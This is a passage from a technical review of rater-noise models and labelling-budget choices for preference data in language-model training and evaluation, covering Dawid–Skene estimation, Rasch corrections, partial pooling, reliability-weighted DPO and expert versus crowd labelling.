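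They then trained a model to predict a range of possible rewards for each response, and scored each response by the low end of its range. This penalises responses that are good by one standard and terrible by the other. The harmful response scored higher 13% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell only from 68% to 66%. The model was trained without any record of which standard each rater had used. But scoring by the low end is cautious, and on matters of taste it would favour bland responses that nobody dislikes.

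A simpler way to preserve information about disagreement is to predict the share of people who would choose each response. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains AI judges to do this, and proves that suitable scoring rules reward an honest probability even when each training example has only one label. Such a judge would report 60% for A both in the firmly split population and in the one where everyone prefers A. Both forecasts would be right, but the developer would still need to repeat questions to know whether to offer some users B.

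## Modelling noise for each rater

A standard reward model gives every label equal weight, regardless of who supplied it. A *per-rater noise model* adds parameters for how each person answers and estimates them together with the rewards. The simplest version has one parameter per rater and treats any departure from a shared standard as error. The most complex version gives each rater a separate reward function, so two raters can have different preferences without either being wrong.

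### One number per rater

Crowd-BT, a 2013 variant of the Bradley–Terry model, gives each rater an accuracy parameter η. With probability η the rater gives the answer that the ordinary formula would produce, and otherwise the opposite answer. Other models use a *rationality* parameter β, which multiplies the reward gap. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) sets out both approaches. If Δ is the reward gap in favour of A and σ is the logistic function, the chance of choosing A is

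$$\eta\,\sigma(\Delta)+(1-\eta)\,(1-\sigma(\Delta)) \quad\text{(accuracy)} \qquad\qquad \sigma(\beta\Delta) \quad\text{(rationality)}$$

In *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026), each rater has a parameter β that ranges from −1 to 1. A rater with β = 1 follows the Bradley–Terry formula, one with β = 0 answers at random, and one with β = −1 systematically picks the worse response.

| Reward gap | Ordinary rater | Accuracy model, η = 0.8 | Rationality model, β = 0.4 |
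|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 60% |
| 3 | 95% | 77% | 77% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 80% | 92% |

The accuracy model suits a careless rater, who makes mistakes however obvious the answer is. Someone who reads half the queries and clicks at random on the rest has an η of 0.75. The rationality model suits a rater who reads everything but struggles to tell similar responses apart. At a gap of 3 these two raters look the same, so a developer would need some very easy queries to tell which kind they have.

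Both models reduce the influence of unreliable raters. For close pairs, the information in a label is proportional to β², so a label from a rater with a β of 0.5 carries a quarter as much information as one from a rater with a β of 1. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes several ranking methods that work this way.

The labels alone don't determine the scale or sign of β. Doubling every reward and halving every β leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, and so does reversing the sign of both. Analysts therefore have to fix the scale, for example by setting the average β to 1, and assume that raters are right more often than wrong.

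A single number can't describe a rater who judges code well and poetry badly, or one who simply has different tastes. It also can't describe Marek's decline over a session, which requires a parameter that changes with time.

### Dawid and Skene's estimation loop

In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for classifying patients when clinicians give conflicting answers. The method gives each rater a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often they give each answer when each answer is true. If a query allows "A is better", "tie" and "B is better", the matrix has nine entries. Each row covers one true answer and adds up to 1, so the model estimates six numbers per rater. These can represent habits that a single accuracy figure would not show, such as choosing "tie" to avoid a decision.

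It may seem odd that anyone can estimate accuracy without knowing the right answers. The information comes from agreement between raters. Suppose there are two options and raters make independent errors. If two raters have margins (2*p* − 1) of *m*₁ and *m*₂, they agree with probability

$$\frac{1+m_1m_2}{2}$$

With three raters, the three pairwise agreement rates are enough to find each rater's margin. For example, if rater 1 agrees with rater 2 on 77% of items and with rater 3 on 68%, and raters 2 and 3 agree on 62%, the accuracies of raters 1, 2 and 3 must be 0.95, 0.80 and 0.70.

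With many raters and incomplete data, Dawid and Skene's method finds the answer by repetition:

1. For each item, start with the share of raters who chose each option, and treat it as the probability that the option is right.
2. For each rater, use these probabilities to estimate the confusion matrix. If *γᵢₜ* is the probability that the right answer to item *i* is *t*, the chance that the rater answers *k* when *t* is right is

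$$C_{tk}=\frac{\text{sum of }\gamma_{it}\text{ over items where the rater answered }k}{\text{sum of }\gamma_{it}\text{ over all the rater's items}}$$

3. Average the probabilities over all items to estimate how common each right answer is, π*ₜ*.
4. Recalculate each item's probabilities with Bayes' rule, by multiplying π*ₜ* by the matrix entries for the answers that raters gave:

$$\gamma_{it}\propto \pi_t\prod_{j} C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}$$

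5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose two options are equally common, and accuracy is currently estimated at 0.95 for Ines and 0.60 each for Marek and Ruth. Ines chooses A and the others choose B. The odds in favour of A are 19 × (0.4/0.6)², or about 8.4 to 1, so the method gives A a probability of 89% even though most of the raters chose B. In the next round, this item counts as 0.89 of a correct answer for Ines, which raises her weight slightly further if her accuracy on the other items is below 0.89.

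Each round fits the data at least as well as the last, but the loop can settle on a local optimum instead of the best solution. Karger, Oh and Shah (2013) warn in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* that the result depends heavily on the starting point. The basic model also has no equivalent of the reward gap, so it assumes that a rater is as likely to err on an easy pair as on a close one. A rater who happens to get many close pairs will therefore look less reliable.

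### Severity and discrimination

Testing organisations usually work with scores, and describe raters with *item-response models*. In Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, the example is the many-facet Rasch model. It gives the log-odds that a rater will award a score of *k* instead of *k* − 1:

$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}}=\theta-\delta-\rho-\tau_k$$

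Here θ is the quality of the response, δ is the strictness of the criterion (such as accuracy or coherence), and ρ is the rater's severity. Each extra unit of severity divides the odds of the higher score by *e*, about 2.7. The thresholds τ*ₖ* are also specific to each rater. If they are far apart, the rater needs strong evidence to leave the middle of the scale.

This model gives every rater the same ability to distinguish good responses from bad ones. Park's model of essay marking, described earlier, adds a discrimination parameter for that ability, which has much the same role as β. Neither model can represent raters who rank good responses differently because they value different qualities.

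Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tested the Rasch model on 6,312 ratings from OpenAI's early work on summarisation. Fifteen raters had scored summaries of news articles produced by 19 sources, including language models, human writers and a rule that copied an article's first three sentences. On raw scores, the best language model was T5, which had learned from example summaries. After the Rasch correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked highest, ahead of T5 and the human writers.

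This reversal would be important, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers suggest that harsh raters had lowered the human-feedback models' scores. But most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they handled, so harsh raters should have lowered every source's scores by similar amounts. The researchers also fitted the model to each source separately, because they could not estimate a version that included the source. Scores from separate fits are comparable only if their scales are linked, and the paper doesn't describe how they would be. The researchers call the work a proof of concept.

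Item-response models also depend on overlap between raters. If one group scores only responses that nobody else scores, you can't tell from the data whether low scores come from harsh raters or bad responses.

### Rationality that depends on the rater and the query

Liu and colleagues point out in their survey that a rater may be reliable on some prompts and much less so on others. Some models therefore give each rater a different β for each type of prompt. Others predict β from facts about the rater, so they can estimate reliability even for someone who has given very few labels.

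Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, take the second approach. Their β is a weighted sum of the rater's characteristics. The reward is a weighted sum of 2,048 features of the response and is the same for every rater. Fitting both sets of weights at once is difficult, so their algorithm alternates between improving the reward weights and the rationality weights. It holds one rationality weight constant to fix the scale.

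They applied the model to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM and estimated how rationality differed from that of a baseline group:

| Rater characteristic | Difference in β | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 35–44 | +0.188 | 0.183 to 0.192 |
| Aged 55–64 | +0.283 | 0.277 to 0.289 |
| Somewhat familiar with language models | +0.203 | 0.196 to 0.210 |
| Located in the United States | +0.158 | 0.149 to 0.167 |
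| Fluent in English | +0.009 | 0.004 to 0.014 |
| Unsure whether they had used language models directly | −0.079 | −0.087 to −0.070 |

A high β means that a group's choices closely follow the shared reward function. Its members may be careful, or the shared function may fit their tastes better. PRISM's participants also wrote their own prompts, so some groups may have asked questions with more clear-cut answers. The high β for people in their late fifties therefore doesn't show that they are more rational than younger people.

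The intervals are probably also much too narrow. The analysis treats the comparisons as independent, but about 1,500 people made 28 each, so the effective number of labels is smaller.

### A separate reward function for each rater

None of these models can fully represent a team in which Ines wants short answers and Marek wants long ones. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) starts from a more general description, in which each rater has their own utility for each response, plus random noise.

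Estimating a separate, full reward function for each rater takes far too much data. With 2,048 features and 1,500 raters, the model would have to learn about three million weights from PRISM's 42,306 comparisons. A common solution is to build each person's reward function from a few shared patterns. In one model that Liu and colleagues describe, the reward depends on information about the rater through a *low-rank* matrix. If 38 rater characteristics could interact freely with 2,048 response features, the matrix would have 77,824 independent entries. Using three shared patterns reduces that number to roughly 6,300.

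A developer can use a model like this to predict that Marek will choose the long response, but not to decide whether to give him one. The model also treats a rater's consistent mistakes as preferences.

### How many labels a rater model can save

Karger and colleagues worked out the potential saving for the simplest case, in which each item has a right answer and each rater has one accuracy *p* for all items. Their result depends on the average squared margin:

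$$q = E[(2p-1)^2]$$

To reach an error probability of ε, the best method needs a number of labels per item proportional to

$$\frac{1}{q}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

Majority voting can need as many as 1/*q*² times the logarithm, because it gives guesses as much weight as good answers.

The average squared margin equals the square of the average margin plus the variance of the margins. A mixed crowd is therefore more informative than a uniform crowd with the same average accuracy, if the developer can tell its members apart. The table compares two invented crowds with uniform ones. Its last two columns show how many labels per item are needed for a 1% error when each label comes from a randomly chosen rater. These figures are exact or close approximations.

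| Crowd | Mean accuracy | *q* | *q* of a uniform crowd | Labels needed, if accuracies are known | Labels needed, by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half at 0.95, half at 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 9 | 19 |
| 10% perfect, 90% guessing | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 38 | about 540 |

In the first crowd, the best weighting counts one accurate rater's vote as much as 14 votes from inaccurate raters. In the second, where 10% of raters are perfect and the rest guess, the developer can ignore everyone except the perfect raters. A random sample of 38 raters has a 98% chance of including at least one perfect rater, and when it doesn't, a coin toss is right half the time. A majority vote also counts the guesses, which obscure the perfect raters' answers.

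Karger and colleagues prove that their method achieves this scaling without knowing the accuracies in advance. Like Dawid and Skene's loop, it alternates between weighting answers by each rater's reliability and estimating that reliability from the rater's agreement with the weighted answers. It weights a rater's answer to an item by their reliability on the other items only, so that the answer doesn't count towards its own weight. The guarantee covers only the scaling. Following its exact numbers would mean collecting over 400 labels per item for the first crowd.

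The method also needs enough overlapping data to learn who is reliable. With ℓ labels per item and *r* items per rater, it beats majority voting only if

$$(\ell-1)(r-1)q^2>1$$

Below this threshold, Karger and colleagues saw no method do better than a majority vote. To pass it with four labels per item, each rater in the first crowd has to label at least three items, and each rater in the second at least 35. If every item gets only one label, the left-hand side is zero, because no two raters can be compared on the same item. A reward model can partly get around this by comparing a rater's choices with predictions learned from other people's labels on similar pairs.

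In a test on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 28 workers answered 50 questions about which of two colours was closer to a third. The estimated *q* was 0.175, the same as for a crowd in which every worker has an accuracy of 0.71. The theory predicted that the method would overtake majority voting at about five labels per question, but it did so at about eight.

### When raters can't be identified again

A developer can choose each query after seeing the earlier answers, and collect extra labels for items that are still in doubt. Karger and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, this reduces the number of labels needed by at most a constant factor if every worker is a stranger who completes one batch and never returns. The number still scales as (1/*q*) log(1/ε).

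The developer can choose which items to label but not the quality of the next rater. If 90% of the people in a crowd guess, nine out of ten additional labels will be guesses, whichever items the developer chooses. An excellent rater will also have left by the time the developer can identify them from their answers.

There are exceptions, such as when some raters are perfect and the rest guess. The developer can then divide 10,000 items into 100 groups of 100 and give each group to new raters until two of them agree on every item. Two guessers would almost never agree on 100 items, so the matching answers are almost certainly right. The method relies on the good raters being perfect, because two raters with 95% accuracy would give identical answers to a group only about once in 20,000 attempts.

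Karger and colleagues conclude that adaptive methods need a good reputation system for workers. Companies that hire raters for weeks at a time can build one, since they can recognise good raters and give them more work.

### Reliability-weighted training

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applied Dawid and Skene's method to preference data for language models. Its framework, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization, estimates a confusion matrix for each rater and the most probable answer for each pair. It discards probable ties and, in training, gives more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree.

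They added the framework to three existing methods that train directly on preferred and rejected responses: direct preference optimization (DPO), SimPO and IPO. The baselines gave every rater an equal vote and discarded ties. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to a GPT-4 model's on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, after a correction for length.

| Model and method | MultiPref, equal votes | MultiPref, reliability-guided | HelpSteer2, equal votes | HelpSteer2, reliability-guided |
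|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 35.6% | 38.3% | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, SimPO | 60.5% | 63.3% | 28.6% | 40.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, IPO | 42.0% | 42.9% | 38.7% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, DPO | 50.8% | 52.0% | 44.3% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SimPO | 73.1% | 80.1% | 31.0% | 38.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, IPO | 54.6% | 55.8% | 47.6% | 48.2% |

All 12 results improved, though several only slightly. On a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, ten of the 12 improved. The largest gain there was for Llama 3 trained with SimPO on HelpSteer2, which scored 6.1% with the standard version and 26.1% with the reliability-guided one. Both scores were below the 36.9% the model had before any preference training.

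Most of the benefit came from the new labels rather than the weights. For Llama 3 with DPO on MultiPref, the new labels alone raised the AlpacaEval score from 35.6% to 37.5%, while the weights alone raised it to 35.8%. The weighting in the tested version is quite mild, since an evenly split pair still gets a weight of 0.50, compared with 0.88 for a unanimous one.

It is less clear that the improvement came from knowing who gave each label. Dawid and Skene's method raised the share of ties in MultiPref from 12% to 29%, so the framework trained on fewer and less contested pairs. Huang and colleagues also tried removing pairs on which raters had reported low confidence, and this helped less, with a score of 36.1%. A closer comparison would remove the same number of pairs, choosing those with the most evenly split votes and ignoring who cast them.

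The results for HelpSteer2 add to this doubt because the public data contain no rater identifiers. Huang and colleagues substituted each label's position in the list, so "rater 1" may be many different people. They found clear differences between positions, but only some pairs had more than three raters, and those pairs may have been unusual. If the framework works without real identities, much of its benefit may come from handling disagreement better in general.

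### Few labels per rater

Some MultiPref raters had estimated reliabilities below 0.4. Huang and colleagues found that most of these raters had labelled very few pairs. Their low scores were mainly due to chance, but the framework still reduced their influence.

*Partial pooling* addresses this problem by combining each rater's own estimate with the group average:

$$\hat\theta_j=\omega_j\,\hat\theta_{\text{own}}+(1-\omega_j)\,\hat\theta_{\text{group}},\qquad \omega_j=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V_j}$$

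Here τ² is the variance of the true values across raters, and *Vⱼ* is the error variance of the rater's own estimate, which shrinks as labels accumulate. Suppose severity varies between raters with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the random error in a single score has a standard deviation of 20. After four scores, *Vⱼ* is 400/4 = 100, so ω is 0.5, and a rater whose scores have averaged 12 points low gets an estimated severity of 6 points. After 16 scores with the same average, ω is 0.8 and the estimate is 9.6 points.

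The same idea works for accuracy. If the group's average accuracy is 75% and the model gives that average the weight of 20 labels, a rater who gets one of three answers right has an estimated accuracy of 70% instead of 33%. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) builds rater quality into a Bayesian version of the Bradley–Terry model, where prior assumptions can similarly limit extreme estimates.

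Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, tested partial pooling on the scores from 0 to 100 that 1,394 people had given in PRISM. A single reward model, trained on everyone's preferences, first gave each response a reward *r*. Raj then predicted each person's score as

$$\text{score}=\alpha_j r+\beta_j$$

where the slope α shows how strongly the person's scores respond to the reward, and the offset β (not the rationality parameter) shows how generous they are.

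| Method | Typical error on new scores, in points |
|---|---|
| Reward model without adjustment | 27.13 |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| Separate lines with partial pooling | 23.33 |

Compared with one line for everyone, partial pooling cut the error by 8.58% and separate lines cut it by 7.02%. The difference matters most for people with little data. Partial pooling beat the single line at five ratings per person, though not at three, while separate lines needed about 20.

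However, the adjusted rewards were no better at predicting which of two responses a person preferred. Accuracy was 68.34% both with one line for everyone and with partial pooling. This had to happen, because the predicted difference between two scores from the same person is

$$(\alpha_j r_A+\beta_j)-(\alpha_j r_B+\beta_j)=\alpha_j(r_A-r_B)$$

The offset disappears, and a positive slope can't change which response scores higher. One of the 1,394 people had a slightly negative slope, but this didn't affect the measured accuracy.

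Most of the improvement came from the offsets. Adjusting them alone reduced the error by 7.46%, and part of the gain remained even when Raj shuffled the rewards so that they carried no information. The method had mainly estimated which raters give high scores. This helps a developer who has to compare scores from different people, but it adds little to a dataset of choices. On MultiPref, where the labels are ordered preferences instead of scores, Raj's formula predicted an 18% improvement, but the actual improvement was 0.5%.

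Raj also reports that models trained on pairs relabelled with the adjusted rewards predicted new people's preferences 9 to 13 percentage points more accurately. But the adjustment can't change the winner of a pair that one person judged. The improvement may therefore come from replacing people's labels with the reward model's predictions, which removes many random mistakes even without modelling the raters.

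Knowing a rater's background is a poor substitute for having their labels. Of six characteristics Raj examined, only gender clearly predicted either of the two parameters, and it explained 1.8% of the variance in the offsets.

### Stale parameters and shared errors

A reliability score describes the rater at the time of measurement. Harik and colleagues found that old estimates of examiners' severity could eventually make scores worse. Raj's results are more encouraging, since the error still fell by 7.55% when he fitted the parameters to the earlier 80% of the ratings and tested them on the rest. But his test covers only the time people spent taking part in PRISM, and a rater on a long contract has more opportunity to drift.

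Errors that raters share are harder to deal with. Dawid and Skene's method estimates each rater's reliability from their agreement with others, so if most raters prefer long responses, it will treat length as part of the right answer. Careful raters who choose a better short response will then look unreliable, and their votes will count for less. This can make a rater model do worse than a majority vote, which gives all raters equal weight.

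In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) simulated such a case with questions that tend to mislead people. In a famous example, people read about a politically active woman named Linda and judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. For each question, three simulated labels favoured the biased answer and one favoured the correct answer. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a language model.

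The language model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time before this training and less than 2% afterwards. Changing the rationality parameter made no difference, whether it was 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 1 or a random number for each question. With three votes against one, the best-fitting reward gap satisfies

$$\beta\Delta=\ln\tfrac13\approx-1.1$$

A smaller positive β makes the gap larger, but can't make it positive.

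Horter and colleagues then had another AI model, the judge, estimate whether each label reflected a bias, and lowered β for those labels only. The language model can learn to favour the correct answer once the biased labels have less than a third of the β of the others. With this change, it was right 67.6% of the time. Nearly all the improvement depended on how well the judge detected the bias. For 21 types of bias that the judge detected with over 85% accuracy, the language model improved by more than 80 percentage points over ordinary training. For four types that the judge could barely detect, the improvement was one point at most.

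These were simulated labels on questions with known answers. With ordinary preferences, an AI judge that marks some human choices as biased may be overruling what people want, a risk of paternalism that Horter and colleagues acknowledge. Their approach also doesn't depend on who gave the label, so it can complement a rater model but isn't one.

### Minority views that look like unreliability

A model that assumes one right answer per pair cannot represent a lasting difference in values. Suppose raters split 60% to 40% on every pair over whether the longer response is better. The model would estimate the majority's accuracy at near 100% and the minority's at near 0%. It would then reverse the minority's votes, since a rater who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right, and end up as confident as if all the raters had agreed.

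Huang and colleagues say that their "latent true preference" is a statistical summary and need not be the objectively correct answer. But their method gives less weight to people who often disagree with it. The benchmarks wouldn't show any harm to a minority, because they measure the average verdict of an AI judge.

Partial pooling has a milder version of this problem. It pulls the estimates for raters who gave few labels most strongly toward the average, and Raj warns that these raters may come disproportionately from underrepresented groups. The method made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters.

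Before reducing a rater's weight, a developer can check whether the rater is guessing or holds a minority view. Two raters who guess between two options agree about half the time, while two who share a minority view agree much more often. Repeating questions also helps separate guessers from people with firm views, though neither check can rule out a lasting misunderstanding.

### Choosing a noise model

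Assuming i.i.d. noise is adequate when raters share a goal, make independent errors and have similar accuracy. If margins average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, *q* is 0.26 instead of 0.25, and even perfect knowledge of each rater would save only about 4% of the labels. Assuming i.i.d. noise may also be the only practical option when the data contain no rater identifiers or only one or two labels per person. In that case, assigning queries to raters at random prevents one model's responses from all going to the harshest or least careful people.

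Fitting an accuracy parameter for each rater helps when accuracy varies widely and raters label enough of the same items for the model to estimate it. It helps most in a crowd with many guessers, where the saving can be more than tenfold. A severity parameter helps whenever developers compare scores from different raters, and Raj's results suggest that with partial pooling it can help from about five ratings per person. It adds nothing to pairwise comparisons, because severity cancels out.

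Richer models are necessary when raters' apparent errors form a pattern. If someone is accurate on some topics and not on others, the model should let that person's reliability vary by topic. If the same people keep disagreeing in the same way, the model should give them different reward functions. For Ines and Marek, the supervisor could keep a shared reward model and add one partially pooled weight per rater for length, instead of fitting 2,048 weights for each person. A thousand labels each should be ample for estimating that weight if the pairs include enough long and short responses of similar quality.

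## Dividing a labelling budget among items, raters and repeats

A developer who can afford 10,000 labels can have one person label each of 10,000 items, or ten people label each of 1,000 items. The developer can also use some of the labels to ask raters the same question twice. Some researchers recommend one rating per item and others recommend more than ten, largely because they want to measure different things.

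### Ranking systems with one rating per item

The clearest evidence for labelling more items with fewer ratings each comes from machine translation. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) studied translations of 181 documents by 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems. Professional translators marked the errors, which a formula converted into scores. Three translators rated every output, so the researchers could simulate smaller studies by drawing subsets of the nearly 140,000 ratings.

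*Stable ranking probability* measures how often a repeat of a study would support its conclusions. It is the chance that every significant difference between systems in one study points the same way in another. By this measure, studies that rated a set of documents once were consistently more stable than studies that rated half as many documents twice.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose one system's advantage over another varies between items with variance τ², and each rating adds an independent error with variance σ². With *N* items, *K* ratings per item and a total of *B* = *NK* labels, the variance of the average advantage is

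$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\tau^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{K}\right)=\frac{K\tau^2+\sigma^2}{B}$$

With a fixed total number of ratings, increasing *K*, the number of ratings per item, can only increase the variance of the estimated mean score. If the variance between items (τ²) is 1 and the variance of the rating error (σ²) is 4, using two ratings per item instead of one raises the variance of the estimate by 20%, and using ten nearly triples it. This is because rating a new item helps average out both rating error and differences between items, while rating the same item again helps only with rating error.

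This assumes that items are free. If a new item costs *c* times as much as a label, the best number of ratings per item is

$$K=\sqrt{\frac{c\,\sigma^2}{\tau^2}}$$

If the variances stay the same and an item costs four times as much as a label, the best number of labels per item is four. Chatbot prompts are usually cheap, but medical cases are expensive when a doctor has to write them.

Riley and colleagues caution that their raters were experts and that they studied only rankings. Their simulated repeats also drew on the same six or seven raters for each language, so any taste those raters all shared would have made the results look more stable. They cite an earlier study of crowd workers, which concluded that each translation needs at least 15 ratings for a reliable score. The goal of that study was an accurate score for each item, so errors on different items couldn't cancel out.

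### Testing how well a model matches human opinion

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They simulated a perfect model, whose answers vary exactly as people's ratings do, and a second model with some added distortion. They checked how many ratings a statistical test needed to show that the perfect model was better. They fitted the simulation to real data, including 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people.

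For a fixed total number of ratings, the test usually became more sensitive as the number of ratings per item rose, even up to 100. With 1,000 items, it needed at least 25 raters per item. This result is for *mean absolute error*, the distance between the average human rating and the model's average answer, averaged over all items.

The difference from Riley and colleagues' result comes from using absolute distances. When a developer averages plain scores, rating errors on different items cancel. Errors in either direction usually make an absolute distance larger, so they don't cancel. Suppose ratings of an item have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the flawed model is off by 5 points, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. With one rating and one model answer per item, the perfect model misses by 22.6 points on average and the flawed one by 22.9. With 100 ratings and 100 model answers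 per item, they miss by 2.3 and 5.1. Even with a hundredth as many items, the random error in the average is only about one and a half times as large, while the gap between the models is eight times as large.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended this approach to categorical ratings, such as "toxic" and "not toxic". For every dataset, at least one metric needed no more than 1,000 ratings in total, almost always with more than ten per item. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, recommend more ratings per item for capturing the range of opinion and, generally, more items for checking whether a model matches the majority vote.

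These simulations treat every rating as if it came from a different person. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) tested what changes when the same people rate many items. In one of their datasets, DICES, the same 123 people rated all 350 chatbot conversations for safety. The researchers resampled it in two ways, drawing either new raters for each item or the same group for all items. For the toxicity comments, which people had rated in batches of 20, the researchers kept the batches together instead.

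The table shows p-values and the smallest budgets that brought them below 0.05. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the models were equally good.

| Test | New raters for each item | Raters kept across items |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, accuracy, 5,000 ratings | p = 0.019 | p = 0.045 |
| DICES, mean absolute error, 1,000 ratings | p = 0.020 | p = 0.032 |
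| Toxicity, accuracy | 500 ratings needed | 2,500 ratings needed |
| Toxicity, mean absolute error | 500 ratings needed | 1,000 ratings needed |

These figures are for a flawed model with 30% of its responses changed at random. With 20% changed, the accuracy test on DICES needed 25,000 ratings when each item had new raters. When the raters stayed the same, even 50,000 weren't enough.

Pandita and colleagues conclude that ignoring raters' behaviour across items substantially understates p-values. This is true for a developer who collects ratings from a fixed group and then analyses them as if they were independent. But the two columns also describe different studies. In the first row, one method draws 40 raters for the whole study, while the other draws 40 for each item and can use nearly all 123 raters. A developer who actually spreads the work over more people gets a real gain in precision.

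This helps to explain the conflict with Riley and colleagues. When one group rates every DICES item, *K* is both the number of ratings per item and the number of people in the study, so when *K* is 1, one person judges everything. Riley and colleagues could still divide the documents among six or seven translators in their single-rated studies. A developer can therefore keep one rating per item and hire more raters.

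The best number of ratings per item for accuracy also varied between datasets. It was 40 on DICES and one on the toxicity comments, so Korn and Welty's advice to label more items for majority-vote accuracy doesn't always hold. The toxicity result may come from having only five ratings per comment, because resampling them can't add new opinions. When Pandita and colleagues kept only five DICES raters, the DICES p-values behaved much like those for toxicity.

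### What each purpose requires

A developer who wants to know how the public divides over one response needs many people to judge it. A margin of error of ten percentage points requires about 96 randomly chosen people, so 10,000 labels would cover only about 100 responses.

| Purpose | Where most of the budget should go |
|---|---|
| Rank systems by average quality | New items with one rating each, spread over many raters |
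| Test how closely models match the average rating of each item | More than ten ratings per item |
| Describe how people divide over an item | About 100 people per item |
| Train a reward model | New pairs with one label each |

The argument for spending training labels on new pairs rather than repeats is that a reward model combines evidence from similar pairs, so it can average out random errors without a second label on any of them. If labels are 70% accurate, a majority vote of three is right 78% of the time. Under the squared margin Karger and colleagues use, (2p − 1)² for accuracy p, the vote is worth 0.32 and three separate labels total 0.48. Keeping all three labels instead of only the majority avoids that loss, but they still cover one pair instead of three.

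There is less direct evidence. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) compared ways of spending a fixed number of labels on a search model. The model was better at ranking a relevant passage near the top when every query had one labelled passage than when a quarter of the queries had four. The extra labels were for different passages, so this is only an analogy for second opinions. One label per comparison is also the usual practice in RLHF. *ResponseRank* (2025) used a dataset with four labels per comparison and picked one at random to imitate ordinary data collection.

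More pairs don't help if their labels are poor. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, adding 12 million uncurated pairs produced almost no improvement. But an eight-billion-parameter reward model trained on 290,000 pairs from a curated set beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

### A few hundred expert labels

By the squared-margin measure, a label from an expert who is right 95% of the time is worth five labels from crowd workers who are right 70% of the time. An expert can therefore charge up to five times as much per label and still be good value. The expert may be worth even more if crowd workers make the same mistakes.

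Google's advertising team reports a much larger saving in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025), which describes training models to recognise unsafe advertisements, such as clickbait. A language model first labels a large set of ads, and an algorithm groups similar ones. Where the groups overlap, the algorithm finds pairs of similar ads with different labels and sends them to experts. The experts' answers train the next version of the model, and the process repeats.

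After five or six rounds, the team had about 250 training examples for a harder task and 400 for an easier one. It compared the results with training on about 100,000 crowd labels, using Cohen's kappa between each model and the experts:

| Model and task | 100,000 crowd labels | A few hundred expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters, easier task | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, harder task | 0.13 | 0.13 |
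| 3.25 billion parameters, easier task | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, harder task | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The larger model improved considerably, and the smaller one did about as well with far less data. Kappa between experts was 0.81 on the easier task and 0.78 on the harder one, compared with 0.59 and 0.41 between crowd workers and experts. Krause and Chang say that expert labels need a kappa above 0.8 to beat crowd labels reliably, although results on the harder task improved at 0.78.

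The experiment doesn't show how much of this improvement came from expertise, because the expert sets also contained deliberately chosen examples, and about 40% of them were unsafe, compared with 5% in the crowd data. A fairer test would have given the same chosen ads to crowd workers. The crowd's kappa was also measured on those ads, which the algorithm had chosen because they were confusing, so the crowd may do better on ordinary ones. The experts' labels served as both the training data and the test, which favours a model that learns their particular reading of the rules.

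Google has an interest in making its own method look good. The reduction in these experiments was about 250- to 400-fold, and the title's figure of 10,000 refers to production systems for which the post gives no detailed results. Developers can also combine cheap and expensive labels, which *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) found works better than using either alone under some conditions.

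### Choosing the query and the rater together

Most query-selection algorithms choose which questions to ask but not which raters to ask. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) presents an algorithm that selects both. All raters in its model share one reward function, a weighted sum of features, but each rater has a separate rationality β for each topic, so a lawyer's answers might follow the reward function closely on legal questions and loosely on music.

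Let **z** be the difference between two responses' features, and *P* the chance that the rater picks the better one. A label then adds the following information about the weights:

$$\beta^2P(1-P)\,\mathbf{z}\mathbf{z}^\top$$

The algorithm adds these contributions together in a matrix *H*. A *D-optimal* design makes the determinant of *H* as large as possible, which makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible in volume. The increase from one more label depends on a single number:

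$$\beta^2P(1-P)\times \mathbf{z}^\top H^{-1}\mathbf{z}$$

The first factor measures how much this rater's answer would show about the size of the reward gap. The second measures how little the earlier labels have shown about this kind of difference between responses. From a small initial set of labels, the algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Calculate the score for every available combination of query and rater, using the current estimate of the weights.
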